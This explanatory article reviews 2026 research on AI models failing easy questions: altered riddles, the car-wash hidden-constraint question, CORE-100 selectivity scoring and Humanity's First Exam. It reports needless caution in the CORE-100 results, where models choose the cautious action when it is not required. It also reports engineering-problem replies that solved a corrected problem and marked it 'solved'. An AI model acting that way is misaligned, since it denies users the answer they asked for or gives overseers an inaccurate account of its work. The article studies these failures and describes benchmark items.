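The usual explanation for these failures is that the famous puzzle appears many times in the training data, and similar text triggers the memorised solution. *the base model lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to a driver's muscle memory when someone has reversed the car's controls. Training strengthens every process that produces the right answer, so a model can keep the memorised response to a common riddle even after it has developed a more general ability to solve it. The post adds that models may give the old answer even when they have detected the change.

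To test directly for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But memorisation doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35% of the altered riddles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had memorised just as many originals, solved 86%.

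A rival explanation is that the model treats the change as a typo and answers the question the user probably meant. People do this too, and it is often helpful. For example, a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational, but this statement becomes false without the word "rational", since √2 × √2 = 2. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that when the word was missing, models readily put it back and proved the familiar statement.

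Much of the evidence for recall fits this explanation equally well. A model can restore the original wording only if it knows the original, so repair also predicts more errors on memorised riddles and fewer once the text no longer resembles a famous puzzle. The replies are more informative. In another of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can never collide. The models gave the answer to the original, in which each ant picks either direction at random, and one of them said it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable repair. In the reply about the 300 kg boat, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the new limit, and two of its planned trips carried more than 100 kg, so it had not mistaken the limit for a typing error. It still assumed, as in the original, that the group needed several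 trips. The models that made the claims about starved lions and a duck called Chicken also accepted the new wording, but they invented reasons to keep the old answer.

Repair does explain most of the recent models' errors in the engineering study. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems in the first round. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 then solved a corrected problem and reported it as "solved". The models were probably not recalling particular solutions, because the researchers had generated the problems themselves. An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would miss it. The evidence is fairly narrow, since eight of the 12 replies concerned the beam with the gauge. It also relies on AI models, rather than engineers, to classify the replies.

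The wording of the status made a large difference. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 to 30 and Opus 4.8's from 9 to 30. Opus 5 had usually described the flaw anyway, so the new option may mainly have given it a suitable way to report it. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, so the option probably also prompted it to look for one. The new wording also reduced the number of valid problems Opus 4.8 solved, from 24 to 19.

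The altered text can also be ambiguous, which is a flaw in the test, and some of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles have this problem. The intended answer to the lion puzzle is the room with the fire, apparently because the text mentions a fireplace, but few readers would find that obvious. Another puzzle asks how a dog crossed a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The answer is that the dog is bald, and under the marking rules any other explanation is wrong, however plausible. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did rewrite 43 of the more open-ended questions to restrict the choice of answers, for example by asking whether a bald dog or a frozen river is more likely.

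To allow for ambiguity, Fascendini and colleagues accepted any logically valid answer, including a horse called Sunday that leaves town on a Monday. The models still solved only 51% of the altered riddles, while 100 people, who each saw three, solved 80%. About 91% of the models' errors came from treating a straightforward question as if it had a trick. That is a reasonable default, because most texts that look like riddles do contain one, but a model should drop it when the text plainly gives the answer.

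## The car-wash question: should I walk or drive?

Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Unlike the altered riddles, this question has no famous original whose answer a model could repeat, but it resembles many ordinary questions about short trips, where walking is good advice. It differs from those questions because it has a *hidden constraint*, an unstated fact that determines the right answer.

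A Mastodon user posted the question on 15 February 2026 after four chatbots had all recommended walking (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *The Model Says Walk*, 2026). The post spread quickly, and larger tests followed within days.

### Fifty-three models, eleven runs each

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports a test by Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models. The article also promotes Opper's tools for giving models extra context, so the company benefits if readers conclude that models need help. But Opper has published all the replies, so others can check the counts.

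Each model received the question without a system prompt and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. In a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Over ten more runs, five models were right every time, 15 gave mixed answers and 33 were wrong every time. Wunderlich describes the second set of results as worse, but average accuracy hardly changed. It was 21% in the single run and 20% (106 of 530 answers) in the ten. The single run was a good guide to the whole group but a poor one to some of the models in it:

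| Model | Single run | Correct in ten more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Drive | 10 |
| GLM-5 | Drive | 8 |
| GPT-5 | Drive | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | Walk | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Drive | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Walk | 4 |
| Sonar Pro | Drive | 4 |
| Sonar | Drive | 0 |

A model can find the right reason in one conversation and miss it in the next. GPT-5's correct replies explained that the car had to be at the car wash, while its wrong ones discussed fuel efficiency. In the single run, Kimi K2.5 correctly explained that walking would leave the car behind, but it got half of the next ten runs wrong.

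Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was right once for a bad reason. Its reply in Opper's data compared the pollution from driving with that from producing a walker's food. It added that this hardly matters over 50 metres, then recommended driving, partly to avoid leaving the car unattended. In the next ten runs, Sonar always chose "walk". Wunderlich counts it among the 33 models that never get the question right and says the correct answer isn't accessible to them. But Sonar had already given that answer once, and the other 32 models might also get it right occasionally, despite failing ten times in a row.

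A model could be consistently wrong even when its replies took the car into account. In Opper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 answered "walk" in all ten runs, but several of those replies also mentioned the need to drive the car there for the wash. They justified walking as an earlier trip to pay or look around, which was not part of the user's question.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong in all ten runs. Both replied in about two seconds in the single run, compared with nearly six for GPT-5, so they may have reasoned less under the developers' default settings, which Opper used for every model. Grok 4.1 Fast was right eight times with reasoning switched on and never with it off. But reasoning was not enough for every model. Kimi K2 Thinking was right twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never. Gemini 3 Flash was right all ten times, although it replied in under two seconds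 in the single run.

### One model's rate and 10,000 people

To find out whether people make the same mistake, Opper had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% answered "drive". GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of ten runs, so Wunderlich concludes that it was about as reliable as the average person.

GPT-5's 70% estimates how often one model answers correctly, while the survey's 71.5% is the share of people who were right when each was asked once. Two very different populations could produce the survey result. In one, 71.5% of people would always say "drive" and the rest would always say "walk". In the other, every person would have a 71.5% chance of saying "drive" each time. If everyone could answer ten times without remembering their earlier answers, 71.5% of the first population would be right all ten times, but only 3.5% of the second. The survey would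 have had to ask the same people more than once to tell these populations apart.

The survey is best compared with the single run, in which 21% of the models were right, because each person and each model answered once. The comparison is still loose, since the 53 models are not a random sample and many are versions of one another. Some of the wrong answers in the survey may also reflect haste, because Wunderlich describes the respondents as having two buttons and no time to think. Random error in the survey is only about one percentage point either way, while GPT-5's ten runs are consistent with a success rate anywhere from 40% to 89%.

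### From a preference to mixed answers

Counting replies gives only a rough idea of how strongly a model prefers one answer. Li and colleagues measured the preference directly in seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. After the question they added the word "Final:" and calculated the probability that the model would continue with "walk" or "drive". The models did not generate any text. Their score is the log-odds of the two answers:

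s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking, and a negative one favours driving.

The model Qwen3.5-27B scored an average of +2.2 over six wordings of the question with the car wash 100 metres away. If "walk" and "drive" are the only possible answers, the softmax formula converts this score to a 1 / (1 + e^2.2), or 10%, chance of "drive" at temperature 1. This percentage is only an illustration, because it treats the average as the score for a single prompt and assumes that the model answers immediately.

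The same calculation in reverse turns Opper's counts into rough scores. Five correct answers out of ten correspond to a score of zero, seven to about −0.8 and one to +2.2. If a change of wording moved the score by 1, a model at 50% correct would shift to 73% or 27%, which a user would soon notice. Qwen3-4B, the model with the strongest preference for walking, had an average score of +13.8, or about one "drive" in a million answers, so a change of 1 would make no visible difference. A model therefore gives mixed answers when the two options are nearly balanced and repeats the same error when the wrong one is far ahead.

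A model's preference before reasoning may not predict its answer afterwards. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favour driving before reasoning, with an average score of −2.4. At temperature 1, that score corresponds to choosing "drive" 92% of the time, but in Opper's test the model chose it in only one of ten runs. Opper's test used different wording, a different distance and a different answer format, and it let the model reason before answering. Any of these differences could have changed the result.

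### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where the customer doesn't need a car. The sensible answer for the coffee shop is to walk if it is near and drive if it is far. A model that fully understood the car-wash question would favour driving at every distance.

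The table gives four models' scores at the shortest distance, and the first tested distance at which each model favoured driving to the car wash.

| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Favours driving to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 200 m |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

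The purpose of the trip did affect the models' scores. Changing the errand from getting a coffee to getting a car wash lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score at 10 metres from +6.1 to +2.4. This made "drive" about 40 times as likely relative to "walk", but raised its probability only from 0.2% to 8%. Averaged over all distances, the reduction in score ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across the seven models. In six of them, the preference for walking short distances was still stronger than the effect of the trip's purpose.

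GPT-OSS-120B was right at every distance because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, so a small reduction was enough to make it favour driving. Its car-wash score still fell as the distance grew, like the other models' scores.

Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden constraint shifts the curve of scores by a roughly constant amount without overriding the effect of distance. They support this with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the car-wash and coffee-shop curves. Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The shift also varies somewhat. For Qwen3.5-27B, it was 3.7 at 10 metres and 2.4 on average. The better evidence is that six models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and driving to a distant one. The car has to be there in both cases,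 so the distance must have changed the answer.

The sweep also suggests that the same model can consistently give the same wrong answer at one distance and give mixed answers at another. Qwen3.5-27B switched to recommending driving somewhere between 800 metres and 1 kilometre, so its answers should split about evenly near the switch.

One further sweep varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service needed, and another varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase. In both, most of the six models tested answered correctly at every value. The scores still changed with price or distance, but the constraint shifted them far enough to keep the answer correct.

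### When there is no need for the car

GPT-OSS-120B's result shows why a correct "drive" can be ambiguous. A model may give that answer because the car has to be there or because it tends to recommend driving. To tell which, Li and colleagues ask a second question, in which the user is going to the car wash to pick up a gift card for a friend. The car isn't needed for that, so the better answer is to walk.

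Let p_A be the probability that a model says "drive" when the constraint is active, and p_R the probability that it says "drive" when the constraint has been removed. *Selectivity* is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always says "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always says "walk" has 0 − 0 = 0. Choosing by coin toss also gives 0. Only a model that always says "drive" for the wash and "walk" for the gift card scores 1.

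Its average accuracy on the two questions is

½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

Subtracting this from p_A, the accuracy on the first question alone, leaves

½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

The first term in the brackets is how often the model recommends driving when there is no need to, and the second is how often it recommends walking when the car is needed. A test with only the first kind of question therefore overstates a model's performance if needless driving is its more common mistake.

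The gift-card pair comes from the researchers' Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts that they ran ten times each on 14 models. The models had the most trouble with *presence* constraints, which require something to be at the destination. They averaged 61.5% on those and between 82% and 93% on other types, such as the constraint that a shop must offer the required service. GPT-OSS-120B got only 32% of the presence questions right, so its preference for driving in the log-odds test did not carry over to its written replies.

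HOB is less suited to measuring selectivity because its paired questions differ in more than the constraint. In one pair, for example, one question mentions a road trip and the other a birthday. The researchers therefore built a second test, CORE-100, with 100 pairs that differ by only a few words. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" makes the item light enough to carry on foot. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the best action for each version, and the edit had to change which action was best. One candidate pair, which had the same label as the gift-card scenario, failed this validation even after a rewrite, so the researchers left it out.

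### Ten models on 100 pairs

Li and colleagues gave CORE-100 to ten models in July 2026 and ran every prompt seven times. In the table, the "cautious" action is the one the constraint would require, such as driving.

| Model | Cautious when needed | Cautious when not needed | Selectivity | Rank by first column | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 2= | 1 |
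| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | – | – |

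All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a constraint, so the usual one-sided score overstated their performance. Under paired scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first place to fourth, and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth. The new order at the top is uncertain because the 95% intervals of the top five models overlap heavily. The figure for human raters is probably too high, since the researchers selected the questions that these same raters agreed on.

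The seven runs also show how much of the error was random. CORE-100 has 400 prompts because each scenario comes in two further versions with an added clause. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in all seven runs on 95% of the prompts, and was not right in five or six runs on any prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same pattern at 90%. Their overall accuracy was barely higher than these percentages, so they must have got the remaining prompts wrong in nearly every run. Their mistakes were therefore almost entirely stable errors, even at a temperature of 0.7. Qwen3-32B was less consistent, with five or six correct runs on 7% of the prompts.

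Presence constraints were again the hardest. When the constraint applied, the ten models succeeded on average 73% of the time for presence and at least 92% for every other type. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. That fits GPT-5.4, which was right on 47% of presence questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on all of them. There were only 16 scenarios of this type, so even a perfect score is limited evidence.

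Automatic marking can introduce its own errors. In a separate check, Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 about the hidden constraint and had it mark some of the replies. For versions of the question without the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct replies as wrong. When the researchers gave it only the question, the correct answer and the reply, its marks agreed with the recorded choices in all 480 cases.

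### Do the models know better?

If a model can explain that a car must be at the car wash, lack of knowledge doesn't explain its failure to say "drive". *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a wider set of mistakes. Its test, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests, each with an impossible premise and about six distracting numbers. In one, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect after a discount. The correct response is to say that the supermarket won't accept the tokens, without working out the change.

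The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 44.5% and GPT-5.4 in 41.2%. The other eight ranged from 8.8% for MiniMax-M2.7 to 27.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. They selected questions that made models fail. If a model spotted the problem in a naturally worded question, they rewrote the question to hide the problem better. They also ran each final candidate five times and kept it only if it usually produced the failure. They used four of the 12 tested models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to select the questions, so the test may be especially hard for those four.

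The marking is also strict. A reply fails if it points out the impossible premise but still helps with the request. That makes sense for the supermarket tokens, but in another example a student plans to study to raise their score on an exam that is already over, and the request also mentions the fee for a retake. A reply that corrected the misunderstanding and then planned for the retake might be more useful than a refusal, but it could fail under these rules.

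Wu and colleagues' main evidence that models have the knowledge comes from retesting four models on cases where they had noticed the problem but complied. When told that the premise was impossible, or asked about the fact alone, the models corrected themselves in at least 90% of cases. This is hardly surprising, since their original replies had already mentioned the problem. The result is weak evidence about replies that never mentioned it, which made up 60% of DeepSeek-R1's replies.

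A second experiment supports the claim better. The researchers added a general instruction to check whether the tools, materials and conditions allowed the task. The share of DeepSeek V4 Pro's replies that raised no objection fell from 43% to 5%, and the share that avoided the trap rose from 13% to 43%. The instruction did not supply the missing facts, so the model must already have had them in many cases. The size of the effect is less certain, because in the main test, which used the same questions without the added instruction, 52% of replies raised no objection, not 43%. That difference is too large to be chance over 1,145 questions, so something else may have changed between the tests.

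Every SaliTrap question has an impossible premise, so the experiment could not detect whether the instruction also made models reject reasonable requests. Fixes for the car-wash question have the same problem.

### Prompts that bring the car to mind

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports an apparently complete fix. Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions, with the distance set at 100 metres. One component of the instructions was STAR, a four-step interview technique in which the model describes the situation, task, action and result.

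| Added instructions | Correct runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and user facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

The rise from 0 to 17 is far too large to be chance. Jo also credits the user facts with a further 10 percentage points and the background with 5, but 20 runs are too few to establish differences that small. If STAR alone and the full set of instructions had the same true success rate, all three failures would still fall in the same group about 23% of the time.

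Telling the model where the car was parked helped less than making it state the task. All 17 correct STAR replies stated a task about getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones stated a task about the person. This looks like the forks described earlier, where a few words largely determine the rest of the answer. But Jo only compared finished replies, and the model may have phrased the task differently because it was already likely to give a different answer. Inserting each version of the task and sampling many continuations would settle whether the phrasing changes the answer.

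The fix worked far less often inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the short STAR prompt worked in all 100 runs with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside InterviewMate's instructions, which run to more than 60 lines, the same four steps produced no correct answers in 20 runs with one user's profile and six in 20 with another's.

Jo argues that the longer instructions made the model answer before it had reasoned. Those instructions told it to lead with specifics and keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. In one separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four STAR steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. This explanation is plausible, but the longer instructions also made the model play a candidate in a job interview, so the experiment cannot isolate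 the effect of answering first. Jo also did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the model might have answered correctly without it.

Li and colleagues tested three more general prompts on CORE-100 with four models. The prompts told the models to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity score by 0.04, the only statistically reliable improvement among the 12 combinations of prompt and model. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 choose the cautious action 0.4 percentage points more often when it was needed and 4.9 points more often when it wasn't.

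Listing conditions had seemed to work on HOB. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs rose from 66% to 75%, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 51% to 58%. But Llama's score on questions with an active constraint, which the prompt was meant to help with, fell from 67% to 57%. A large gain on questions without the constraint hid the decline in its overall result. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question, so its gain on HOB can't be dismissed for the same reason, although it did not recur on CORE-100.

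These results don't refute Jo's. The four models already chose the cautious action 87% to 100% of the time when it was needed, so they had little room to improve, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on Jo's question. CORE-100 also requires the choice on the first line of the reply, so any visible reasoning the prompts add comes after the answer, the order Jo blames for the failures. But Jo never asked a matching question in which the car was unnecessary. If STAR also made the model recommend driving to collect a gift card, it would have changed the model's default answer without making it better at telling when the car is needed.

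### Since the question became famous

The published car-wash results cover no models released after the first half of 2026, and no one seems to have reported repeated runs on the autumn releases. The closest evidence is from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models repeatedly on a broad set of easy questions.

As with the other published puzzles, a correct answer to the original question is less informative now. In a later poll on Opper's website, models recommended taking the car, and one cited the published test to support its choice. That model named GPT-5 among the models that pass, although GPT-5 had failed three of its ten runs. The gift-card question is a useful check because a model that has only learned from the internet that the answer is "drive" will get it wrong.

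## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions that must be answered right every time

Most of the puzzles so far became known because someone noticed a chatbot failing them. Google DeepMind used such failures to build Humanity's First Exam, a large test with repeated runs, and released it on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, Google's data-science competition website. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The new test has 544 easy prompts, 228 with text only and 316 with an image. To get full credit, a model has to answer all the prompts in a related group correctly in every run.

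### From viral failures to a list of skills

Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. The mistakes fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. They left out image generation, which is harder to mark objectively. They then collected 500 pilot prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. Many of these required several skills at once, so a wrong answer did not show which skill was missing. The researchers labelled the prompts by skill and grouped similar ones, which produced a list of 23 narrower skills, such as following symbolic rules or doing simple sums.

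The researchers wrote new prompts, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to test only one skill and had to cause at least one error in a panel of five models. It also had to meet three criteria meant to capture what makes a failure go viral:

- *Simplicity*: the task and the mistake are easy to explain.
- *Relatability*: people can solve it with common sense or by looking, without special knowledge.
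- *Shock value*: a failure looks absurd in a model that can do much harder things.

This left 321 seeds, of which 136 made it into the final test. These cover 20 of the 23 skills, and structural analogies ("A is to B as C is to D") are among the three that dropped out. Each seed and its three variants form a *family* of four prompts. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. The variants therefore test whether a model can repeat a skill, while the CORE-100 pairs test whether it notices that a small edit has changed the best action.

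### How a family is scored

*Family pass^4* is the chance that a model answers all four prompts correctly in four runs each, which makes 16 correct answers out of 16. *Family pass@4* is the chance that it solves the family at least once, which most naturally means getting at least one of the 16 right. If the four prompts have success rates p₁ to p₄ and the runs are independent, then

family pass^4 = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^4

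family pass@4 = 1 − [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^4

These measures extend pass^k and pass@k from one prompt to a family. Adding runs or variants makes the first harder to satisfy and the second easier. The overall score is the average over all 136 families.

One public seed shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. A variant could show a different sign or ask about a different letter. Faisal reports that the researchers ran each prompt six times, without a system prompt, web search or code. The standard estimator would average over the 15 ways of choosing four of those six runs. A prompt with six correct runs then contributes a factor of 1 to family pass^4, one with five contributes 1/3, one with four contributes 1/15, and one with three or fewer contributes 0. Here are some invented results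 for the neon-sign family:

| Correct runs out of six, for each prompt | Accuracy | Family pass^4 | Family pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 96% | 33% | 100% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 83% | 1% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4% | 0% | 67% |

The published scores seem to involve this kind of averaging. The top score, 92.4%, corresponds to 125.7 of the 136 families, whereas counting the families that passed would give a whole number.

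A low family pass^4 can have different causes. In the third row of the table, the model gives mixed answers to all four prompts. In the fourth row, the model consistently gets one variant wrong and always gets the others right. Both models score close to zero, but running the prompts again and taking the most common answer would probably help only the model in the third row.

### Results for 18 models

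The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single run and reached 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on that measure with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

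These scores are higher than the single-run figures might suggest. Astra was right on 97.8% of single runs. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently over all the prompts, it would have got all 16 answers right on only 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so on 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. An error rate of 2.2% means an average of 0.35 wrong answers per family, but only 7.6% of families had any, so those families averaged between four and five wrong answers each. That average is consistent with Astra always failing one of a family's four prompts, or with it giving mixed answers to several.

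Some news coverage confused families with questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrote that the best model still gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. That figure is the share of families in which Astra made at least one mistake in 16 answers. Astra was wrong about one time in 45 on a single run of a single prompt.

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. They use it to ask whether models fail because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. The gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. But family pass@4 was between 98.5% and 100% for the 12 models in their main comparison, which included both the best and the weakest. For those 12, the gap is within 1.5 percentage points of 100% minus family pass^4, so it adds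 almost no information beyond family pass^4 itself.

A high family pass@4 is also weak evidence of ability if one right answer in 16 is enough, because a model that guessed with a 25% chance of being right each time would get at least one right 99% of the time. A stricter version could require at least one correct answer to each of the four prompts. The published scores probably weren't calculated that way, because a model that got everything right on fewer than a fifth of the families is unlikely to have solved every prompt at least once in nearly all of them.

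The ranking has some random error too. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes how the researchers calculated confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*. A computer draws 136 families at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the score. It does this 10,000 times to see how much the score varies. It draws whole families because the four prompts in each are related and so aren't independent evidence. A score of 92.4% has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 points either way, and a score of 80.5% has one of up to about 7. So Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is probably real, but Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is less certain.

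### Why images matter more than text

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for another 23%. Images appear in 58% of the prompts. If all the perception errors came from those prompts, models were wrong on them at least 1.9 times as often as on text-only prompts.

None of the puzzles in the earlier sections requires looking at a picture, so the headline scores probably overstate how often current models fail easy text questions like those in this test. But the 73% may not apply to each model. If it pools the answers of all 18, it mostly describes the weaker models, which made most of the mistakes, and a strong model could have a different mix of mistakes.

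Extra reasoning also helped much more with text and symbols than with images. This is probably because a model can use more steps to recheck a sum or a list of conditions, but if it has misread the third letter on the neon sign as green instead of yellow, further reasoning will often start from the same mistake. A higher reasoning setting is therefore worth trying on a text puzzle that a model sometimes gets wrong, but is less likely to help it count coffee mugs in a photograph.

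The test has too few prompts to establish how well models do on particular kinds of text puzzle. Just 57 families are text-only. Constraint satisfaction, which includes following negative or formatting instructions, has 13 families, and following symbolic rules has eight. Common-sense and physical reasoning, probably the best match for the car-wash question, has only four, and causal and counterfactual reasoning has two. A model that got one variant wrong in one common-sense family would lose up to a quarter of its score in that category.

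### How the selection of questions affects the scores

To exclude questions that were trivial for every model, the researchers kept a seed only if it caused at least one error when they ran it four times on each model in the panel. They ran these tests in May and June 2026 on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Because this removed many of the questions that models reliably got right, the scores don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general.

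The filter is not very strict, though, because a seed needs only one error in 20 answers to pass. A seed that all five models got wrong 5% of the time would pass 64% of the time, and even one with a 1% error rate would pass 18% of the time. Some of the seeds may therefore be questions that the models nearly always answered correctly, which helps explain how the best new models could reach 98% on a test built from questions that earlier models had missed.

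The choice of panel could also affect the ranking. It had two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, so there were twice as many chances to pick questions that a Gemini or a Claude model would fail. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this gives OpenAI's models an advantage. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. The selection also makes comparisons across generations unreliable, because the researchers chose seeds that mid-2026 models failed, not those released in the autumn.

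People find the questions easy but still get some wrong. According to Faisal, each seed in the final test was answered correctly by at least three of four human raters, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers only the seeds in the final test, then more than a third of those seeds had one wrong answer among the four, though not always from the same rater. The best models scored higher in a single run than the raters did in a single attempt, although the models' figure also includes the variants. The raters did not answer four variants four times each, so no human score is comparable to the models' family pass^4.

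Under this scoring, one wrong answer in the key fails the whole family for every model that responds correctly. Astra lost credit equivalent to about ten families, so not many more than that can have wrong answers in the key, unless Astra happened to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

### Who runs the test and who can check it

Google DeepMind wrote the questions, chose the panel and ranked its own models alongside its competitors'. Two OpenAI models finished ahead of Google's best, so the result does not suggest favouritism. Outsiders still cannot check most of the result, because 432 of the 544 prompts are private. Keeping them private stops models from recalling published answers, as they may do with the earlier puzzles. But Google can see the private questions, so its competitors, which can't, have to trust Google to keep the questions out of its training data.

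The 112 public prompts are equivalent to 28 families. Anyone can use them to look for badly written questions or to test a new model, but they are too few to confirm the ranking, because the margin of error on a score near 92% is about 10 points either way.

The scores also depend on how much reasoning each model did, and Rojas points out that the ranking can change as companies adjust their reasoning settings. A consumer chatbot might do better than the same model did in this test if it has code tools that help with counting, or worse if it answers easy questions at a low reasoning setting to save money.

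The test will also keep changing. Until 15 December, Kaggle is running a contest that offers $50,000 worth of merchandise for everyday questions that current models get wrong. If Google adds the winning questions to a later version, scores may fall even though the models have not become less reliable.

### Families of logically equivalent questions

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, also score groups of related questions, but vary only the wording and collect one answer to each version. They use 350 families of five: a base question and four rewrites based on rules of logic. One base question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The correct answer is yes. The rewrites are:

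- the *contrapositive*, which replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining";
- a *double negation*, which asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet;
- a *negation flip*, which asks whether the ground is not wet, so that the correct answer becomes no;
- a passive version, which asks whether the ground "is made wet" and serves as a check on harmless rewording.

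Some families use other rules, such as swapping statements about "all" and "some". *Family consistency* is the share of families in which a model answers all five versions correctly.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
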